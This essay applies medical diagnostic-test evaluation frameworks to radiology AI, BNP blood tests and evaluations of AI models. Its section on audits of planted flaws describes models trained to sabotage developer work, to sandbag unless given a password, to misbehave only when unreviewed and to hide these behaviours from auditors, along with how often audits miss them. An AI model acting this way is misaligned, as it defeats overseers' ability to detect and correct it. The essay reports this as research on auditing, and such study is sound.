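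AI products for radiology, where the product is itself the diagnostic tool, have had the most systematic audits. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology: 100 commercially available products and their scientific evidence*, Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) listed 100 products, from 54 companies, with the CE mark, the certification a medical device needs for sale in Europe. They searched a medical research database and the companies' websites, and asked the companies for papers. They assigned each of the 237 papers they found to one or more levels.

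They adapted the levels for software. They split level 1 into technical feasibility, such as whether the software gives reproducible results, and potential clinical usefulness, such as whether its measurements correlate with those of other methods. Level 2 became the accuracy of the software without a radiologist. A study qualified for level 3 if it showed that the software added something to the diagnosis, for example by comparing how well radiologists performed with and without it.

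The last change makes level 3 easier to reach. Fryback and Thornbury used level 3 to mean a change in the referring physician's thinking. A radiologist who spots more tumours with the software's help is reading images more accurately, which arguably belongs at level 2 in the original scheme, and the referring physician's thinking may not have changed.

Even by this generous standard, the evidence in 2020 was thin. Van Leeuwen and colleagues found no peer-reviewed paper for 64 of the 100 products. Of the other 36, 18 had evidence at level 3 or above. About two thirds of the papers measured accuracy, and about half were independent of the company selling the product. Companies may have had other, unpublished evidence, since the data behind a European certificate are not public. Many products were also new. Of the 94 with a known launch date, 64 had come out since the start of 2018.

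Antonissen and colleagues updated this audit to March 2023 and also followed the 85 products that appeared both times.

| Highest level of published evidence | All products, 2020 (100) | All products, 2023 (173) | Same 85 products, 2020 | Same 85 products, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 34% | 61% | 19% |
| Levels 1–2 | 18% | 35% | 19% | 39% |
| Level 3 or above | 18% | 31% | 20% | 43% |

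The products that stayed on the market gained evidence over time, and the share of them at level 3 or above more than doubled. The figures also imply that only about one in five of the 88 newly listed products had reached that level, roughly the same share as in the whole market in 2020. Companies were still selling products before publishing the more demanding studies, if they published them at all.

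The share of research at the higher levels stayed about the same. Antonissen and colleagues report that 22% of papers in the first audit were at level 3 or above, compared with 24% of those added since, and describe the share as unchanged. They count 53 such papers in the first audit, whereas van Leeuwen and colleagues had reported 64, or 27%, which would mean the share fell slightly. On either count, more products had higher-level evidence mainly because researchers published more papers of every kind.

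"Level 3 or above" also covers different achievements, from helping a radiologist read a scan to helping a patient live longer. Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2026), in *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening*, report the levels separately for 16 products that analyse lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. Of 60 studies, 42 measured accuracy, 15 addressed level 3 and one addressed treatment decisions. None addressed patient outcomes or societal effects. Only four tested the software prospectively, on new patients as they came in. Research on breast cancer screening is further ahead, and Antonissen and colleagues cite two large studies, MASAI and PRAIM, that appeared too late for their 2023 count.

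Van Leeuwen and colleagues argue that the level of evidence a product needs depends on its purpose, so not every product needs evidence at the top of the hierarchy. If software only takes a measurement that a radiologist would otherwise take by hand, showing that it measures accurately may be enough, and an outcome trial would mainly raise its price. A company that wants health insurers to pay for its product may need to show more. Lung screening programmes have adopted AI on the existing evidence. England's programme uses it as a second reader alongside radiologists, and German rules from 2024 require computer-assisted detection for every screening scan.

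## What do Sackett and Haynes's four phases ask?

About two thirds of the papers in van Leeuwen's audit of radiology software measured accuracy, and nearly all such papers belong to just one of the six levels. But accuracy studies differ greatly in how much they reveal. Comparing very ill people with healthy volunteers is easy and tends to make a test look more accurate than it is. Studying the patients whom doctors are unsure about takes longer, and the results are usually worse. David Sackett and Brian Haynes, two clinical epidemiologists in Canada, built a scheme around this difference in *The architecture of diagnostic research* (2002). It has four phases, each defined by a question about the test that needs its own study design.

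Their example is B-type natriuretic peptide (BNP), a substance the heart releases into the blood when it is under strain. Doctors hoped to use BNP to detect left ventricular dysfunction, in which the heart's main pumping chamber works poorly. The usual reference standard is echocardiography, an ultrasound scan of the heart.

### From known cases to suspected ones

In phase I, researchers ask whether people with the condition have different test results from normal people. Researchers at a British university hospital measured a precursor of BNP in healthy controls and in patients with various combinations of high blood pressure, thickened heart muscle and left ventricular dysfunction. The typical values were far apart and the ranges did not overlap. The researchers called the test "a useful diagnostic aid", but Sackett and Haynes held that a phase I result cannot guide diagnosis, because the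 study includes only people whose condition is already known. A phase I study may still add to knowledge of the disease, and it is a cheap way to discard bad tests, since a test that can't tell obviously ill people from healthy ones needs no further study.

In phase II, researchers reverse the question and ask whether people with certain results are more likely to have the condition than people with other results. They can often answer this with their phase I data. A group at a Belgian university hospital measured BNP in normal controls and in patients with coronary artery disease and varying degrees of left ventricular dysfunction. At the cut-off that best separated the severe cases from the controls, the test looked good both for ruling the condition out and for ruling it in. But doctors rarely need a blood test to tell severely ill patients from healthy people. Sackett and Haynes saw no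 harm in such studies as long as nobody presented them as evidence about routine care.

The Phase III question is whether the test works among patients in whom a doctor would reasonably suspect the condition. A British group invited general practitioners to refer patients with suspected heart failure and gave all 126 both a BNP test and an echocardiogram. About a third had left ventricular dysfunction. BNP performed much less well here than in the hospital studies, and the group concluded that measuring it routinely "would be unlikely to improve the diagnosis" in the community. Unlike the healthy volunteers in earlier comparisons, the patients without the condition had symptoms that led their doctors to refer them, and other illnesses can also raise BNP.

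BNP did better in some later studies. *Evaluation of suspected left ventricular systolic dysfunction* describes a study of 250 patients who came to urgent care short of breath, 39% of whom had heart failure. Of those with a positive BNP result, 90% had heart failure, and of those with a negative result, 98% did not. The same review lists a study of 134 long-term survivors of heart attacks in which a positive result had a likelihood ratio of only 2.25 and a negative one 0.83, so neither was very informative. It attributes the conflicting findings partly to differences in study design, patients and cut-offs.

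Doust, Lehman and Glasziou (2006), in *The Role of BNP Testing in Heart Failure*, considered the test particularly helpful for ruling out heart failure. Lehman had worked on the discouraging study of 126 patients. Even the emergency-department results may make the test look somewhat better than it is, because most of those studies included patients whose diagnosis was fairly clear without it, according to *The utility of B-type natriuretic peptide in the diagnosis of heart failure*.

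The phase IV question is whether patients who have the test end up healthier than similar patients who do not. Sackett and Haynes thought the answer was sometimes self-evident, as when a correct diagnosis leads to life-saving treatment. For tests for early disease in people without symptoms, they thought researchers would usually have to randomly assign people to be tested or not, as in the NHS-Galleri trial.

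Research on a test can also stall in the early phases. Canevelli, Bacigalupo and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Issues in the Clinical Validation of Biomarkers for Alzheimer's Disease*, used the scheme to review tests of spinal fluid. They cite very strong phase I evidence from a meta-analysis of 231 studies (15,699 patients and 13,018 controls), in which levels of the protein tau averaged about 2.5 times as high in patients as in controls. But when researchers used tau to predict which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's dementia, a positive result had a likelihood ratio of only 2.72. Canevelli and colleagues found few phase III studies, which reported lower accuracy, and no phase IV studies.

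### Conditions for trusting phase III

A study can enrol the right patients and still produce wrong results. Sackett and Haynes required an independent comparison of the test with the reference standard, meaning that every patient gets both, whatever the test result. If doctors had sent only patients with high BNP for an echocardiogram, the study would have missed the cases among patients with low BNP, and the test's sensitivity would have looked perfect.

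The comparison should also be blind. Someone who knows that a patient's BNP is high may be quicker to see disease in an ambiguous echocardiogram, which makes the two tests agree more often than they should. Researchers should study a consecutive series of patients, taking everyone who qualifies, so that they cannot leave out awkward cases. For a similar reason, they should include missing and indeterminate results in the analysis.

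The cut-off is another source of error. Researchers who choose it after seeing the results will pick the value that works best for those patients, and part of that success will be luck. The remedy is to fix the cut-off and then try it on new patients. Tests that combine several findings need the same check. Wells and colleagues combined medical history, examination and other tests to diagnose blood clots in the leg. They got similar results at two centres in Canada and one in Italy, but still recommended further testing before widespread use.

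Even a sound phase III study's results may apply only to the setting where researchers ran it. Sackett and Haynes cite unpublished data from J. Wagner on more than 2,000 patients with suspected appendicitis. In primary care, tenderness in the lower right of the abdomen had a specificity of 89% and a positive likelihood ratio of 8, enough to raise the probability of appendicitis from 14% to more than half. On hospital surgical wards, the same sign had a specificity of 16%, and its positive and negative likelihood ratios were both about 1, so it was of no use in diagnosing appendicitis there.

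The sign became useless in hospital because the referring doctors had already used it. They tended to send patients with tenderness to hospital, including those without appendicitis, and to keep the others at home. By the time a surgeon saw them, 82% of the patients had the sign. The published figures imply that its sensitivity was about 81% in both places. Sackett and Haynes therefore wanted researchers to repeat a promising phase III study in a second setting, with the kind of patients the test is meant to help. Researchers can't simply correct for the setting, because specificity is not always lower in hospital than in primary care.

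### Four phases beside six levels

Phases I to III all concern accuracy, which is a single level in Fryback and Thornbury's scheme. Phase IV corresponds to their level for patient outcomes. A later version of *The Architecture of Diagnostic Research* (Haynes and You, 2008) added a phase V, on whether the better outcomes come at an acceptable cost.

| Phase | Question about a medical test | Closest of the six levels | Equivalent study of an AI evaluation |
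|---|---|---|---|
| I | Do known cases have different results from normal people? | 2, accuracy | Compare results for models with a planted flaw and normal models |
| II | Are people with certain results likelier to have the condition? | 2, accuracy | Count how many of the flagged models have the flaw |
| III | Does the test work among people reasonably suspected of the condition? | 2, accuracy | Evaluate a series of new models and check every one against a reference standard |
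| IV | Do people who have the test fare better? | 5, patient outcomes | Compare harm to the public with and without the evaluation |
| V (2008) | Are the better outcomes worth the cost? | 6, society | Compare the harm averted with the cost of the evaluation |

Neither scheme can replace the other. A reviewer who records only that a test has "level 2 evidence" may be referring to a study that compared athletes with dying patients. Using the phases prevents that mistake, but they don't cover changes in doctors' beliefs or treatment plans. If a phase IV trial finds no benefit, the phases don't help a reviewer tell whether doctors ignored the test results or the treatment failed.

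Other writers number the phases differently. In *Medical Diagnostic Tests*, phase III is a randomised trial of a test's consequences, which Sackett and Haynes would call phase IV.

### Audits of models with planted flaws

AI researchers can rarely be sure that an ordinary model has no hidden flaw, but they can give a model a known flaw by training it further until, for example, it flatters users or sabotages certain tasks. Such a model is called a model organism, by analogy with the mice and flies that biologists study. Auditors who don't know what the flaw is then try to find it, and the researchers count their hits and misses. Because these studies use known cases, they provide phase I and II evidence.

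The most encouraging result comes from Anthropic, which builds the Claude models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent tested all five and produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs, and classified all five models correctly.

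The agent's summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had also recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but averaging the scores hid those transcripts, and the researcher found them by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. The accuracy therefore depends on both the agent and the person reading its results, just as a scan's accuracy depends on both the scan and the radiologist.

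Three saboteurs is also a small sample. An audit that caught such saboteurs only 37% of the time would still catch all three about once in 20 attempts. These saboteurs were also fairly easy to catch, because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained them to hide. The harmless models made the task harder, because they misbehaved more than the models Anthropic sells. If they had behaved as well as those models, the scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs. The choice of controls matters here for the same reason it did for BNP.

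Auditors did much worse when somebody was trying to fool them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, led from the UK AI Security Institute, studied sandbagging, in which models conceal their abilities during tests. One team prepared five models. Two scored badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team spent 160 person-hours auditing all five. It caught one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

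Taylor and colleagues warn that they can't estimate detection rates from so few models and only one team of auditors. Still, in their practice round, where the models were simpler, reading transcripts and varying the prompts mostly worked, although the auditors missed one sandbagging model. Similar methods therefore looked useful or nearly useless depending on how hard the cases were.

Automated auditors allow larger studies. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an Anthropic team reported that one of its agents uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. The behaviours included inventing citations and secretly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.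 It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which uses a second model to write many varied text openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The success rate also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest, and no tool helped much with the hardest.

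These percentages are a generous kind of sensitivity, because the agent was told that there was something to find and had ten attempts at naming it. Sheshadri and colleagues tested no models without a planted behaviour, so their results cannot be used to calculate specificity. An agent that named ten plausible behaviours for every model could score well on this benchmark but be useless for deciding which models to release.

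Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, did use matched controls. They trained five models to misbehave only when the instructions suggested that nobody would review the answers, and five counterparts to behave well. The two groups could not be distinguished using ten existing techniques for provoking bad behaviour. The researchers then trained each model on open examples of the bad behaviour while letting only a small fraction of its parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) change, reasoning that a model with the hidden behaviour would need less training to show it openly. With 5% of the parameters free to change, every model originally trained to misbehave showed more of the behaviour than its counterpart.

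That is a good phase I result. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model that Sheshadri and colleagues had started with. But Kane and colleagues had picked those seven, using criteria set in advance, for how clearly they displayed the planted behaviour. That resembles testing BNP on patients with pronounced heart failure.

The method's results also depend on what fraction of the parameters can change. If the fraction is too small, no model learns the behaviour, and if it is too large, all of them do. The most informative fraction was 3 to 10% for most of the first five behaviours, 10 to 20% for the AuditBench models, and 15 to 25% in a comparison of a Google model prone to expressions of distress with two models from other developers. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have to choose a fraction without knowing which one works.

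Kane and colleagues also looked at flaws that nobody had planted. One model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes claims to have run code when it cannot run any. For this flaw, training 5% of the parameters produced 64% of the effect of training them all. For two behaviours that an earlier search had not found in the model, including lashing out at users, it produced none of the effect. Unplanted flaws are closer to naturally occurring disease, but the researchers still knew beforehand which behaviour to expect.

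It is uncertain how well planted flaws represent natural ones. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows that planting a flaw often damages a model in other ways, and that the damage changes what auditors find. The paper covers 19 models with harmless planted quirks. A tool that translates a model's intermediate calculations into words revealed the quirk more readily in models that had kept more of their general knowledge and conversational ability. Audits of damaged models may therefore underestimate how well a tool works. Other planting methods leave traces in a model's internal calculations that make the flaw unrealistically easy to find, so audits of those models may overestimate it. Nobody can correct a detection rate for these two effects without knowing which is larger.

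### A phase III study for AI

A phase III study would start with models that are not yet known to be flawed or sound. Researchers might take every major model that several developers plan to release over two years, run the same evaluation on each, and apply a threshold chosen beforehand. They would have to include inconclusive results and models that a developer would rather leave out. The proportion of flawed models would then be realistic, unlike in the two auditing games above, where two or three of the five models were flawed. Suppose an audit catches 90% of flawed models and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. A flagged model then has a 93% chance of being flawed if 60% of all the models are flawed, but only about an 8% chance if 1% are.

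Evaluators would also need to apply the reference standard to every model, including those that pass the evaluation. For a dangerous capability, the standard might be an uplift trial. For a hidden tendency, it could be a much longer investigation by a separate team that has not seen the evaluation's results, followed by months of monitoring after release. Wagner's reference standard for appendicitis was a similar combination of pathology reports for patients who had an operation and an uneventful recovery for those who did not.

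Ordinary practice tends to violate this condition. Developers have most reason to investigate the models that an evaluation flags, so a flaw in a model that passes may go unnoticed. They may also retrain a flagged model before release, and then its behaviour in use is little help in judging whether the original warning was right. Researchers would need to keep a copy of the version they evaluated.

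The appendicitis problem also arises here, in reverse. Suppose a developer runs an audit throughout training and fixes whatever it detects. The flawed models that remain are mostly those the audit cannot catch. If a government institute then runs the same audit before release, the audit will miss nearly all of them, so its sensitivity will be close to zero even if it was high at the start. The institute would need a different test, or a phase III study on models that have already passed through the developer's checks.

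Such a study would be slow because there are few major models. Two versions of one model are not independent cases, any more than two scans of one patient are. A study of twenty models, two of them flawed, would estimate sensitivity very imprecisely, though it could reveal a high rate of false alarms.

### A phase IV comparison

A phase IV study would compare what happens to people when developers use an evaluation and when they don't. None of these audit studies attempted this. Leaving a powerful model untested would be hard to defend, but Sackett and Haynes also allowed comparison with another test, so researchers could compare the usual checks plus a new audit against the usual checks alone.

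Studying the many customised versions of a model that businesses build for their own use would be more practical than studying the few major releases. A company that hosts thousands of these versions could randomly choose half for the extra audit, act on the findings, and count confirmed incidents of harm in both halves. With enough versions, this could show whether the audit reduces common harms such as fraud, though not rare catastrophes.

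## How is a change in decision-makers' beliefs measured?

Sackett and Haynes's phases skip diagnostic thinking, which is level 3 in Fryback and Thornbury's scheme. Fryback and Thornbury suggested two ways to study it. Researchers can ask doctors whether an image helped them make the diagnosis, or ask them to estimate the probability of the disease before and after seeing the image. The first method is easier, but a doctor can call an image helpful without having learned anything from it.

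Thornbury, Fryback and Edwards tried the second method at Michigan on urography, a kidney X-ray. The kidneys pass an injected dye into the urine, and the dye shows up on the film. The researchers asked the doctors who ordered these X-rays what their diagnosis was and how certain they were of it, then asked again once the doctors had the result. Boyle explains that comparing the two answers can isolate what the X-ray added to what the doctor already knew about the patient.

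### Scoring the change

The obvious score is the difference in percentage points. The Michigan researchers used a likelihood ratio instead. By Bayes' rule, dividing the odds after a result by the odds before it gives the ratio that the doctor's change of mind implies:

implied likelihood ratio = odds after ÷ odds before

They then took the logarithm, which turns the division into a subtraction:

log likelihood ratio = log(odds after) − log(odds before)

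| Change in belief | Percentage points | Odds before and after | Implied likelihood ratio | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | +20 | 1 and 2.33 | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| 90% to 98% | +8 | 9 and 49 | 5.44 | 1.69 |
| 99% to 99.9% | +0.9 | 99 and 999 | 10.1 | 2.31 |
| 70% to 30% | −40 | 2.33 and 0.43 | 0.18 | −1.69 |

The move from 50% to 70% is more than twice as large as the move from 90% to 98% in percentage points, but half as large in log odds. A doctor who goes from 90% to 98% cuts the remaining doubt by four-fifths, from 10% to 2%, while one who goes from 50% to 70% cuts it by less than half, from 50% to 30%. Log odds also let researchers add up the evidence from independent results. Two such results, each strong enough to take a doctor from 50% to 70%, would together take a doctor from 90% to 98%.

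The log score better measures how much evidence a doctor took from a result, but percentage points are closer to how people talk about their own certainty. Neither score shows whether the change in belief matters for treatment.

The implied ratio also describes the doctor's response rather than the test. Comparing it with the test's own likelihood ratio shows whether the doctor overreacted or underreacted to the result, but Boyle notes that researchers rarely have the patient counts they need to calculate the test's ratio. The test in the worked example at the start had a positive likelihood ratio of 4.5, so a positive result should raise a doctor's estimate from 10% to 33%. A doctor who goes only to 15% has treated the result as if the ratio were 1.6, and one who goes to 60% has treated it as if the ratio were 13.5.

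### Trouble at the ends of the scale

Near 0% and 100%, small differences in probability produce large changes in log odds. A doctor who writes 99.9% instead of 99% may mean nothing by it, yet that change scores higher than a move from 50% to 90%. An answer of 100% has infinite odds, so it has no usable score. By Bayes' rule, no evidence could change the belief of someone who starts at 0%.

The American College of Radiology ran into these problems in its large study of X-ray examinations between 1974 and 1977. According to Boyle, doctors' estimates before the X-ray were already above 98% or below 2% in more than 13% of cases. Several doctors moved to 0% or 100% despite strict instructions not to. The College's researchers thought these doctors almost always meant a very small or very large probability. That is probably right, but anyone analysing the data then has to choose a number to replace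 the 0% or 100%. For a doctor who started at 50%, replacing 100% with 99% gives a log score of 4.6, and replacing it with 99.9% gives 6.9.

Even after extensive training, only 20 to 30% of the College's doctors chose to answer in odds rather than percentages. Nearly all their answers (98.8%) were round values such as 5%, 10% or 20%. Their estimates could also be quite inaccurate. In 197 limb injuries where the doctor gave a 50% chance of a fracture, fewer than 36% of the patients had one. Boyle preferred to have doctors choose between broad ranges of likelihood, which reduces the problems at the ends of the scale but misses any change within a range.

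Many researchers use a simpler measure, which is how often the leading diagnosis changes. In a before-and-after study of CT in emergency departments, Pandharipande and colleagues (2016) found that the physician's leading diagnosis changed in 51% of patients with abdominal pain. This measure is easy to understand and does not depend on whether a physician writes 99% or 99.9%. However, it leaves out physicians who kept their diagnosis but became much surer of it, and it does not show how many of the new diagnoses were right.

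### Objections to asking doctors

The Michigan clinicians were understandably reluctant to write treatment plans before the test, since no sensible doctor would treat a patient with blood in the urine, for example, without looking further. The method is therefore better suited to measuring beliefs than treatment plans. Wortzman and Holgate also found, with brain tests, that the plans doctors do state can be wrong.

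The stated probabilities may also be unreliable because people who give a number and then revise it tend to stay too close to the first one, which psychologists call anchoring. Boyle cites a study of radioisotope scans at a Boston hospital in which doctors' second estimates stayed near their first despite strong evidence from the scan. Asking for a number beforehand could strengthen this tendency, so a before-and-after study may understate how much a test would change minds in ordinary practice. Boyle adds that the effect seems weaker among experts than novices.

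A more serious problem is that a belief can move the wrong way. Suppose a patient has the disease, and a false negative result lowers the doctor's estimate of its probability from 70% to 30%. If the minus sign is ignored, this mistake gets the same score as a correct move from 90% to 98%. Researchers ignore the sign so that rises and falls in probability don't cancel out in the average, but a test that regularly misled doctors could then get an excellent score. Wittenberg's larger series of body scans showed that such mistakes occur. The remedy is to follow patients until the diagnosis is clear and check whether each belief moved towards it, which takes longer and costs more.

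Some critics doubt that these studies are worth doing, because they examine doctors rather than tests. A doctor who ignores a result may be stubborn, or may have good reason to distrust it. In an early study, Adelstein, Parker and Wagner avoided this problem by using a computer instead of doctors to predict the results of a thyroid test from 21 signs and symptoms. They counted the test as useful for the 21% of patients whose results contained information the computer could not have predicted. This measures what a well-informed doctor could learn from the test rather than what doctors did learn. The method also requires data on how often each sign occurs with each disease, which researchers seldom have.

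The best reply to the critics is that studies of belief can help explain why a test fails to benefit patients. Suppose a trial finds that a new scan does not help patients. If doctors disregarded the results, clearer reports or better training might make the scan useful. If they believed the results and changed the treatment, the problem lies in a later step, perhaps in the treatment itself. On this view, belief studies supplement evidence about patients but do not replace it.

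### Advice that health workers valued

A trial in Nigeria shows how far opinion and performance can diverge. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied advice from a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Here the AI system is the diagnostic aid, and the patients are people. At two clinics in Kano, 21 community health workers examined patients and wrote care plans, which they could revise after the LLM commented on them. A physician examined the same patient separately, provided the actual care, and later judged both versions of the plan without being told which was which. Laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia provided a further check.

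The LLM's advice was a success by the usual before-and-after measures. Across 660 visits, health workers changed the diagnosis in 41% of their plans, the tests ordered in 33% and the prescriptions in 54%. After 95% of visits, they reported that the LLM had helped them provide better care.

The physicians saw little improvement. About 43% of the original plans lacked a diagnosis that they thought necessary, and 19% contained a wrong or unnecessary one. The advice did not measurably change either figure. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points, from 38%. The number of tests that physicians considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients. The laboratory results were also mixed. Health workers dropped some malaria tests that would have been negative, but added tests for urinary infection and anaemia that came back negative. They did not detect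 significantly more cases of the three conditions.

Abaluck and colleagues could also see where the process failed. The LLM made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and those on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, but picked out the better ones only slightly more often than chance. Persuading them to trust the LLM more would therefore have done little good.

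The physicians' judgement is not a perfect reference standard. Academic doctors who reviewed the notes of 59 selected patients clearly preferred the assisted plans, while the on-site physicians saw no significant difference for the same patients. The disagreement seems to come mostly from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics expected these patients to benefit more from the extra care the LLM recommended, and the academics may have been right. But the laboratory results, which do not depend on anyone's opinion of the plans, provide no evidence that health workers got better at choosing whom to test.

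Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, cite the trial as an example of using favourable opinion as a proxy for better decisions. They argue that a better-designed benchmark can't test whether the proxy is valid, because that requires data on outcomes. A larger trial in Kenya supports their argument. It enrolled 9,691 patients, and 103 clinicians were randomly assigned to work with or without AI advice. According to the medical education site ReachMD, documentation and treatment planning improved, but the main clinical outcome did not differ measurably in the short term.

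### Forecasts that depend on an evaluation's result

For evaluations of AI models, the equivalent question is whether a result changes what managers, officials or experts believe about a danger. Several groups have studied this by asking people what they would believe if an evaluation gave a particular result.

The most detailed work on biological risk is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. In it, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then asked how this probability would change if AI reached various levels of performance, such as matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests troubleshooting of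 laboratory experiments.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events. Over eight weeks, the two groups looked for events before 2030 that would change their estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. One candidate was a finding by METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) or a similar group that models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

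The smallest study, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), asked eight experts and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029.

| Respondents | Event | Hypothetical result | Median estimate | Median estimate given the result | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 biology and biosecurity experts | Human-caused epidemic in 2028 | AI matches top virologists on a test | 0.3% | 1.5% | × 5 |
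| 11 AI sceptics | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Evaluators find that models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 0.1% | 1% | × 10 |
| 11 people concerned about AI | Same | Same | 25% | 25% | × 1 |
| 10 superforecasters | Threefold faster AI progress before 2029 | AI beats human researchers on month-long projects | 8% | 18% | × 2.5 |
| 8 AI forecasting experts | Same | Same | 20% | 20.5% | × 1.03 |

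The choice of score matters here as much as it does for kidney X-rays. The biology experts' estimate rises by only 1.2 percentage points, but in log odds the change is about as large as a move from 90% to 98%. Log odds are usually more informative for rare disasters, because a fivefold increase in the chance of an epidemic is important even if the chance remains small. The changes in odds in the table are rough because they compare group medians rather than each person's two answers.

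A result that people already expect has little effect on their beliefs. METR also asked about RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, and both groups thought that scores above human level would tell them little, since many of them expected such scores by 2027. The concerned group in Rosenberg's study already put the chance of the METR finding at 25%, compared with 1% among the sceptics. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was the same with the finding as before, and fell to about 23% if evaluators found no such abilities by the end of 2030. One person could not consistently hold all three estimates, because if one answer to a question would lower a person's estimate, the other has to raise it. The medians can show this pattern because they come from different people, and because Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the estimates for a negative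 answer from the participants' other forecasts.

The METR question was still the best one the two groups found for reducing their disagreement. For the typical pair of a sceptic and a concerned participant, learning the answer would narrow the gap by about 5% on average, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Even a dramatic result from one evaluation would leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

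### What people believe once the result is in

The change in belief that a conditional forecast implies may differ from the change observed after a real result. People answering a hypothetical question have to imagine how the result came about. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that someone who fears AI may picture an alarming version of the event, while a sceptic pictures one that meets the criteria only on a technicality. When a real result arrives, people learn the details and can also find reasons to discount it.

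The virology test provides a partial check on whether experts' beliefs changed as they had forecast. Most participants in the biorisk study did not expect AI to match the top virologists until after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute, working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. If the experts had meant their conditional forecasts literally, the median estimate should have risen to about 1.5%. The institute later put a similar question to 77 forecasters and experts, also counting outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, and the median was again 0.3%. The comparison is only suggestive, because the groups were different and some respondents may not have known about the o3 result or may have expected safeguards to hold. Still, it is a reason not to read 1.5% as what experts came to believe.

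The later survey did observe people before and after a real result. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about an uplift trial by the non-profit Active Site. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group had internet access only, and the other could also use LLMs, some of them without their biological safeguards. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the LLM group would complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% for the internet group and 5.2% for the LLM group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

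Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents gave new estimates, knowing the trial's results. Although the results surprised most respondents, only 26 of the 65 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, while 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

That may be reasonable, because the trial tested models from mid-2025, the forecast was about 2028, and laboratory skill is only one of the things a would-be attacker needs. Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to suppose that a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group. The median estimate of outbreak risk given that result was 0.7%, so respondents did regard such trials as relevant to the risk.

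The survey can't show how much of the change was due to the trial. Respondents had also seen one another's forecasts and three months of other news, which might explain why nine people became more worried after a reassuring result. A comparison group that answered the second survey without seeing the trial's results would have separated the trial's effect from these other influences. The respondents were forecasters and scientists, but the beliefs that matter most for level 3 are those of the managers and officials who act on evaluations.

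A developer could combine the two methods. Managers would record their estimates of the danger before and after an evaluation, and would also state in advance how each possible result would change those estimates. If a manager said that a bad score would raise the estimate from 5% to 30%, but it is still 5% after a bad score, colleagues can ask why. The manager may have a good reason, such as a fault in the test, but would have to explain it.

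## When does a test result change a decision?

Level 4 in Fryback and Thornbury's scheme, therapeutic efficacy, covers whether results change what people do. An evaluation may raise a manager's estimate of a danger from 5% to 30% without changing the model's release date or safeguards. Keeping the original plan could be negligent, or it could be sensible if the disadvantages of acting on a 30% chance would outweigh the benefits.

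### The threshold for acting

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out when a doctor should treat a patient, test the patient first, or do neither. Let B be the net benefit of treating someone who has the condition, and C the net harm of treating someone who does not. If the probability of the condition is p, treatment does more good than harm on average when:

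p × B > (1 − p) × C

Solving for p gives the treatment threshold:

p > C / (B + C)

If the benefit of treatment is four times the harm, the threshold is 20%, so the doctor should treat anyone more likely than that to have the condition.

A test result changes the decision only if it moves the probability across the threshold. In the worked example at the start, a positive result raised the probability from 10% to 33%, and a negative result lowered it to 1.4%. The table shows what a doctor should do with this test for different values of B, with C fixed at 1.

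| B | Threshold | No test (10%) | Negative result (1.4%) | Positive result (33%) | Value of testing, per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Don't treat | Don't treat | Don't treat | 0 |
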